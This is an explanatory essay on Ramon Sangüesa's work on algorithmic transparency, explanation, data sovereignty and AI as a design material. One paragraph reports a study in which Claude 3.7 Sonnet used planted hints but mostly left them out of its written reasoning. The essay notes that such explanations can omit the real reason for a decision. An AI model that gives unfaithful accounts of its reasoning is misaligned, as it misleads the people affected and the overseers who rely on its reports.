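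Sangüesa begins with the economy that the lab's sponsors belonged to, in which raw data are worth little until algorithms turn them into something useful. Companies and governments that can do this have good reason to collect as much data as possible. Following the American scholar Shoshana Zuboff, he describes the result as a surveillance society.

He traces its logic to cybernetics, Norbert Wiener's science of control in machines and living things. Sangüesa does not explain the connection in detail, but the link is feedback. A thermostat measures the temperature, compares it with a target the householder has set, and turns the heating on or off. A recommender system, whose target the company usually chooses, records what people click, updates its predictions and changes what it offers them next.

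In Sangüesa's account, the internet connected computers, the web pooled their content, and "big data" let organisations combine records from many sources. Connected objects then added new ways to collect data, and machine learning began to automate decisions. Organisations that had used data to understand what was happening could now predict what people would do and try to steer them. He thinks this makes it possible to shape individual behaviour across the planet.

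His evidence for that last claim is weak. He notes that more than 80% of searches go through American portals, but this measures how many people a few companies could influence, and is little evidence of how much they do. He also cites the scandal over Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that obtained the data of millions of Facebook users. It was a serious abuse of data, but researchers still dispute whether the company's advertising changed many votes. Sangüesa has better evidence in Virginia Eubanks's *Automating Inequality* (2018), about automated systems that decide which poor Americans get help. The rest of his argument requires only that such decisions affect people who cannot see how they are made.

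Algorithmic transparency means showing what data an automated system uses and how it reaches its results. Sangüesa also wants to know who uses the data and why. He thinks the people affected have lost agency, the capacity to act, because others hold most of the data and the means of interpreting them. He writes that critics of this situation want different things but all demand transparency.

### What a refused applicant could learn

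One of Sangüesa's examples is a person who is refused a loan. To illustrate his argument with invented figures, suppose a bank refuses anyone whose estimated chance of default is above 10%, and its model estimates this applicant's at 12%.

If the bank discloses her data, she may find a telephone bill listed as unpaid that she had in fact paid. She can usefully ask for a correction, but she cannot tell whether the bill affected the decision, or how much. Sangüesa welcomes European data protection law for giving people this sort of access, and calls it a first, tentative step.

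Campaigners often ask for the code as well. Sangüesa agrees that access is essential, but points out that even experts may not understand the code. He claims, without giving a source, that 95% of ordinary software code never runs, partly because programmers are afraid to remove what their predecessors left behind. Unused code is less of an obstacle than he suggests, since an auditor can record which parts run when the bank processes an application.

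His point about neural networks is much stronger. A program written by hand might have a line that adds two points of risk for an unpaid bill. A neural network's code mostly describes how to multiply and add numbers, and what the network has learned is in those numbers. There may be millions of them, and usually no single one stands for unpaid bills. The applicant would learn almost nothing about her case from the code alone. An expert who also had the numbers could rerun the decision but might still struggle to explain it.

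The causal networks Sangüesa studied in the 1990s were different, because a person could follow the arrows from a car's battery to whether the car starts. He does not make this comparison in the essay, or consider requiring banks to use models that people can read. The American computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued for this in her 2019 paper *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead*. She found that readable models are often just as accurate on the kind of data that banks hold.

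If the bank keeps its neural network, it can still offer an explanation, meaning an account to a particular person of why the system produced a particular result. It could change one fact, run the model again and tell the applicant that without the unpaid bill her estimated risk would have been 8%, low enough for a loan. She can use this explanation without understanding the network. Sangüesa hoped that some systems would learn to interpret others and explain them in language that suited the listener. He also feared an infinite regress, in which every explanation would itself need explaining.

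The regress seems avoidable, since the applicant can stop once she knows enough to correct a mistake, apply again or appeal. A harder problem is that several explanations may be true at once. A smaller loan or a higher salary might also have brought her below 10%. The bank can choose which to mention, and it has little reason to choose the one that would help her complain.

Even a complete explanation would not justify the refusal. The bank may be right that lending to her would increase its risk, but she can still ask whether it is fair to judge people by their telephone bills. Sangüesa's other example is a grant that goes to someone else because the programme favours minorities whom funders have systematically excluded. A rejected applicant who understands this might accept it as fair or still object. In both examples, any remaining disagreement is moral or legal, so more technical detail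 will not settle it.

Sangüesa includes the Data Transparency Lab among the initiatives that try to translate fairness and justice into technical methods, but concedes that this is not always possible. FA*IR, for example, can guarantee a group a minimum share of places in a ranking, but somebody has to decide which groups to protect and what share they should have.

He writes that many such initiatives fail because part of the solution is in the social and political practices around the algorithm. He therefore wants engineers to work with other disciplines, within ethical and legal limits. He also borrows the sociologist Ulrich Beck's idea of a risk technology, one that affects a whole society but harms some groups more than others. AI has so far had the greatest effect on the most vulnerable groups. Sangüesa sees some progress in ethics committees and in new design guidelines from professional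 associations, but he mainly recommends a public debate that includes everyone affected.

This is the least developed part of the essay. He does not say who would decide after the debate, or what a bank would have to do if the public disliked its model. The omission is surprising because he had criticised Citilab for teaching residents new skills without giving them a vote.

### Seeing without being able to change

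Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford made the best-known objection to transparency as a remedy in *Seeing without knowing* (2018). They argue that people can see inside a system without understanding it, and can understand it without the power to change it. Disclosure may even make matters worse for individuals by making them responsible for studying systems and finding the faults. They would rather hold the whole arrangement of people, institutions and machines to account.

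Sangüesa anticipates the point about understanding almost completely, but he is less thorough about power. He knows that technical solutions fail when the politics around them stay the same, yet he still wants the public to demand transparency. One can defend him by arguing that transparency is necessary even if it is insufficient. The loan applicant cannot dispute a false record she has never seen, and a regulator can use disclosures on behalf of thousands of people who have no time to read them. The objection is stronger against a tool like FDVT, which gave each user a number and left them to decide what to do about it.

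European law has since moved in the direction Sangüesa wanted. In February 2025 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian customer whom a mobile operator had turned down after an automated credit check. It held that people in this position have a right to an explanation they can understand of how the company actually used their data. A complex formula is not enough, but telling them how different data would have changed the result may be.

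The EU's AI Act also treats systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Their makers must design them so that the banks using them can interpret the results, and people have a right to an explanation of the system's role in certain important decisions about them. But an amendment has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

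Cerrillo i Martínez and Velasco Rico (2025) still trace opacity both to the technical nature of algorithms and to ignorance of the data behind them, and warn that it is hard to hold anyone accountable for a decision when nobody can identify the reasons for it. Language models can now explain almost anything in plain words, which solves much of Sangüesa's problem of translation, but their explanations may not be true. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints about the answers into test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model at the time, used a hint, its written reasoning mentioned the hint only about a quarter of the time. A bank could therefore give its applicant a clear explanation that leaves out the real reason.

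### Who controls the data

Sangüesa also founded MyData Hub Barcelona, which was more directly concerned with power. It is a local group of MyData Global, an international association that held its founding meeting in October 2018 and its first general meeting in Barcelona the next month. MyData Global's *MyData Hubs* listed the Barcelona group by May 2019. The association campaigns for a form of data sovereignty, meaning that people or their communities control the data collected about them. In practice, a person might keep their records in a personal data store and decide which services can use them, or move them from one company to another.

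Progress has been slow. In a 2025 paper for the European Commission, MyData Global complains that the right to move data between large platforms in real time is still mostly theoretical, and that there are few working business models for sharing data. It also concedes that the legal definition of personal data leaves out other data that affect people's lives. The loan applicant, for example, could withdraw her own records from the bank, but the way its model treats an unpaid bill is based on data from thousands of other customers, so she would need to act with others to change it.

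Several of Sangüesa's shorter essays are about this collective side of the question. CCCB Lab summarises his essay on Industry 4.0, the use of connected machines and data to automate factories, as a contrast between the usual story of efficiency and growth and one that puts the community at the centre. In an essay on the internet of things, the network of everyday objects that collect and exchange data, Sangüesa and Ferran Esteve describe how its definition changes with the point of view of the objects, companies, public administrations or citizens. An electricity company might define a smart meter as a way to forecast demand, while a tenant might see it as a record of when they are at home.

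He also wrote about blockchain, a shared record that many computers maintain so that no single organisation has to control it. He notes that its supporters think it could transform relations between small and large players. But the benefits are not distributed in the same way as the record. A neighbourhood could keep its energy data on a blockchain and still depend on one company for the meters, the software and the price of electricity.

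## AI as a design material, 2019 to the present

By January 2019, Sangüesa was head of research in technology and design at Elisava, a design and engineering school in Barcelona, according to Barcelona Metròpolis. Later that year he was again a professor at UPC. He and Ariel Guersenzvaig wrote the editorial for an issue of Elisava's journal *Temes de Disseny* on AI and other new technologies. Guersenzvaig ran a master's programme at the school and had degrees in design theory and ethics.

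At Citilab, Sangüesa had wanted residents to take part in designing technology. The 2019 editorial *AI as a Design Material* is about professional designers, who were starting to put AI into products but could not predict how it would behave.

### A material that is hard to foresee

Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig compare AI with plywood and aluminium. A furniture designer can look up how far a plywood shelf will bend under a row of books, but nobody can look up what a trained model will do with every possible input. A model that keeps learning will also change after the product is released.

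Unpredictable behaviour and change after release are separate problems, but the editorial treats them as one. A photo app's model may never change after release and still label a picture in a way nobody expected. A thermostat that learns when a household gets up changes often, but its owners can easily foresee how. Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig also write that AI systems can start learning from new data whenever they decide they need to adapt. Most products did not work like that in 2019. Engineers typically trained a model and left it unchanged until the next update, so they could at least test each version before releasing it.

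Plywood is predictable partly because it is engineered. Solid timber swells and warps, so manufacturers glue thin layers together with the grain of each at right angles to the next. AI companies have also been trying to make their material more dependable, with partial success. They train models to follow instructions and test them before release, but no set of tests can cover every situation in which people will use a product.

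A model that passes nearly every test may still fail in use, and a designer cannot tell from its score which task will go wrong. Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig wrote that there was no straightforward way to make a model fully predictable, and there still isn't.

Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig also claim that a program trained to recognise dogs never really has a semantic understanding of what a dog is, a claim that has held up less well. They use this program to explain machine learning. In the older approach, programmers described a dog in advance as having up to four legs and up to two ears, which may be tiny or huge, but the world was too varied for such descriptions. In the newer approach, people label many pictures and the program finds numerical patterns that the dog pictures share.

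This was reasonable for an image classifier in 2019, which could label a picture "dog" but could not answer a question about dogs. It is a poor description of current AI agents, which can write a program, run it, read the error messages and correct the mistakes. Labeling things correctly is not enough for this task, because the program has to work. Someone who thinks understanding requires conscious experience can still deny that the agent understands the code, but that objection differs from the editorial's and gives a designer little guidance on what the system can do.

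### Two senses of agency

Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig wanted a concept that both AI and design already used, and chose agency, the capacity to act. Sangüesa knew the AI side well from his research on multi-agent systems. According to the editorial, the idea of an agent helped AI recover after the failure of expert systems, programs that reasoned with knowledge taken from human specialists. These systems learned badly and could fail abruptly when conditions changed. Researchers were also unsure what robotics and language processing had in common. One answer was that both built agents, which acted in either a physical or a virtual environment.

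(The chronology is slightly wrong. The editorial cites James Lighthill's critical report on AI as part of the reaction against expert systems, but Lighthill wrote it in 1973, before the boom in those systems. This does not affect the argument about agency.)

In AI, the word has two main senses. In the weaker sense, an agent acts on behalf of someone else, and its goals are translated from that person's. A traveller might ask a program to find a cheap flight to Rome and let it decide where and when to look. In the stronger sense, an agent pursues its own goals and acts whenever its surroundings require it. A simple example is a warehouse robot that goes to recharge when its battery is low, without waiting for an order.

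Some researchers describe an agent's decisions in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. The flight program might have the belief that fares will rise on Friday, the desire to find a seat for under €100, and the intention to buy one on Thursday. If the purchase is a bad one, the traveller can then ask whether the program was wrong about Friday's fares or translated her wishes badly, perhaps by choosing a cheap flight at four in the morning.

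Designers use "agency" in a looser sense, taken partly from the French sociologist Bruno Latour, in which an object has agency if it affects what people do. A speed bump has agency in this sense because it makes drivers slow down, but it would not count as an agent in AI because it has no goals and perceives nothing. Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig acknowledge this difference and find the similarities between the two uses intriguing. The similarities are helpful for noticing that a product can shape behaviour in ways its designer never intended, but less so for assigning blame, since nobody would hold a speed bump responsible for a damaged car.

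According to the editorial, AI is sometimes a tool, a collaborator and a user at the same time. Suppose a designer is making a running shirt. She could use a model to predict how a knitted fabric will stretch and to propose patterns she had not considered. If another AI system controls the knitting machine, she must also prepare her design for that system to interpret. One article in the issue, by Martijn ten Bhömer and colleagues, explores predictive software for personalised knitted sportswear, though it concentrates on how the software could help human designers.

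The idea of AI as a user challenges user-centred design, which usually assumes that the user is a person. Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig mention several alternatives, including "thing ethnography", in which researchers study daily life from the position of objects. Elisa Giaccardi and colleagues, for instance, attached small cameras to a kettle and other household objects to see what happened around them.

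In 2019 this was mostly experimental, but AI agents now use websites for people, so some designers have to plan for them. An agent booking a hotel needs the price and cancellation terms in a form it can read reliably, and an attractive photograph may not affect its choice. But a person will sleep in the room, which is a good reason to hesitate over another idea in the editorial, treating people and artificial agents as equal, or nearly equal, in agency. The designer may need to satisfy both, but when their needs conflict, the guest's should normally come first.

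### When the user and the system both adapt

Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig think learning systems create a relationship of "co-adaptation", in which the system and the user each change in response to the other. A simplified example of a music service shows why this is difficult to design for, although they do not work through a case themselves.

Suppose the service offers a listener 100 songs a week, beginning with 50 jazz and 50 pop. She finishes 60% of the jazz songs and 40% of the pop songs, or 30 jazz and 20 pop. Jazz makes up 60% of the songs she finished, so the service offers 60 jazz songs and 40 pop songs the next week. She then finishes 36 jazz songs and 16 pop songs, and the service raises jazz to 69%. By the sixth week it is offering 88 jazz songs out of 100, although her mild preference for jazz has not changed.

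So far only the system has adapted. If hearing so much jazz makes her like it more, the mix will shift toward jazz faster. Or she may notice the pattern and skip jazz songs that she likes in order to get some pop back. If she finishes 40% of each, the mix will stay where it is, so she would have to skip even more jazz to restore the balance. The service would then record a dislike of jazz that she does not have. A designer who watched her in the first week would not have seen any of this.

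The same example shows the gap the editorial describes between data science and design. The listener finishes 50 out of 100 songs in the first week and about 58 by the sixth. An engineer who measured completed songs would conclude that the service had improved. A designer who interviewed her might find that she was bored. Both could be right, because they are measuring different things. Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig see no simple way to translate one kind of evaluation into the other, and for now they recommend teams that include both professions.

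This is sensible but incomplete. If the engineer and the designer disagree, the company will probably decide whether eight more completed songs justify boring a listener, and it may prefer the number that is easier to connect with its income. A better test would follow listeners for several months, compare them with others who receive a more varied selection, and ask both groups whether they are satisfied.

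The editorial also warns that people trust a system less when they cannot understand its decisions, and divides the remedies into transparency and explanation, which Sangüesa had discussed the year before. The service might give our listener the explanation "because you finished these jazz songs". This would be true but would omit that she finished so many partly because the service offered her so many.

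Bias can arise from the same kind of loop. Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig cite Latanya Sweeney's *Discrimination in Online Ad Delivery* (2013), which found that searches for names more common among Black Americans were more likely to bring up advertisements suggesting an arrest record. Sweeney could not establish the cause, but one possibility was that the system had learned from users' clicks, in which case it had spread a prejudice among some users to everyone else. This harm is much more serious than a dull playlist, and the person named in the advertisement may not use the system.

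### What designers are responsible for

Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig argue that all design involves judgements about how people should live, even when designers do not notice they are making them. They chose ordinary examples: the speed bump, and the fork or spoon, which roughly determines how much food we put in our mouths. Designers never fully control how people will use a thing, but their decisions still have ethical consequences. They conclude in the editorial that designers need to be prepared for this, especially when theirs are not the only actions that matter.

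It does not explain how to divide the responsibility. In the music service, managers chose to aim for completed songs, engineers wrote the rule that updates the mix, and a designer decided what the listener would see. The designer could add a button for more variety, but may not have the authority to change the aim. Blaming her for everything the service does would be unfair, and blaming the algorithm would be too easy, since people chose each part of it. The editorial cites the philosopher Peter-Paul Verbeek, who locates moral agency in the relations between people and technology. This helps explain how the outcome came about, but a listener with a complaint still needs to know who can fix the problem.

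Another article in the issue, by Richelle Dumond, Kyle Dent and Mike Kuniavsky, proposes guidelines for designers who face ethical dilemmas with AI. The issue also presents *Death Inc.*, an installation about killer robots by the Barcelona collective Domestic Data Streamers. Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig write that the Samsung gun it is based on can select and shoot people without anyone's authorisation. However, a Samsung spokesman told the newspaper *Stars and Stripes* in 2010 that the guns could detect people automatically but not fire at them automatically.

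The editorial extends designers' responsibility to the environment, because machine learning depends on hardware that uses energy. It states that training "common large AI models" emits almost five times as much carbon as an average American car, including its manufacture and fuel. The figure comes from an article in *MIT Technology Review* about *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (2019). In that paper, Emma Strubell, Ananya Ganesh and Andrew McCallum estimated 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, against 57 tonnes for a car over its lifetime.

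But this estimate was for a neural architecture search, an unusual procedure in which a program tries out thousands of model designs to find a good one. Strubell and her colleagues estimated that training an ordinary model of the same family once would emit only about 87 kilograms.

The estimate for the search was also far too high. In *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training* (2021), David Patterson and colleagues, most of them at Google, which had run the search, put the true figure at 3.2 tonnes, about 6% of a car's lifetime emissions. The search had used small stand-in models instead of full-size ones, and its chips and data centres were more efficient than Strubell's team had assumed.

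The comparison with five cars was therefore wrong by a factor of almost 90, even for the unusual case, but the concern behind it was sound. Patterson and colleagues estimated that training GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, emitted 552 tonnes, or nearly ten cars' worth. Within a year of the editorial, a single training run had emitted more than the amount Sangüesa and Guersenzvaig had mistakenly thought common.

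### Back at the computing school

Sangüesa has since returned to university management. Facultat d'Informàtica de Barcelona's *Memòria Acadèmica Curs 2024-2025* (2026), the annual report of UPC's computing school, lists him as vice-dean for institutional strategy and head of studies for the undergraduate degree in AI. He also sat on the school's quality committee, in the seat reserved for the vice-dean responsible for quality. He kept his post when the school changed deans in April 2025. The records of his career found for this report end with that academic year and include no talk, article or interview of his on generative AI.

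Students on the degree he headed had to take a course on the ethical and social aspects of AI. According to Facultat d'Informàtica de Barcelona's *Aspectes Ètics i Socials de la Intel·ligència Artificial* (2025), the course took 150 hours, including private study, and covered ethical principles, law and public policy. Students discussed cases, took part in role-play and wrote three assignments, at least one of them alone. The reading list included Carissa Véliz's *Privacy Is Power* and Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, which is about keeping AI under human control. The course guide recommended Aristotle's *Nicomachean Ethics* as preparation. Ulises Cortés, who had worked with Sangüesa on causal networks in the 1990s, taught the course.
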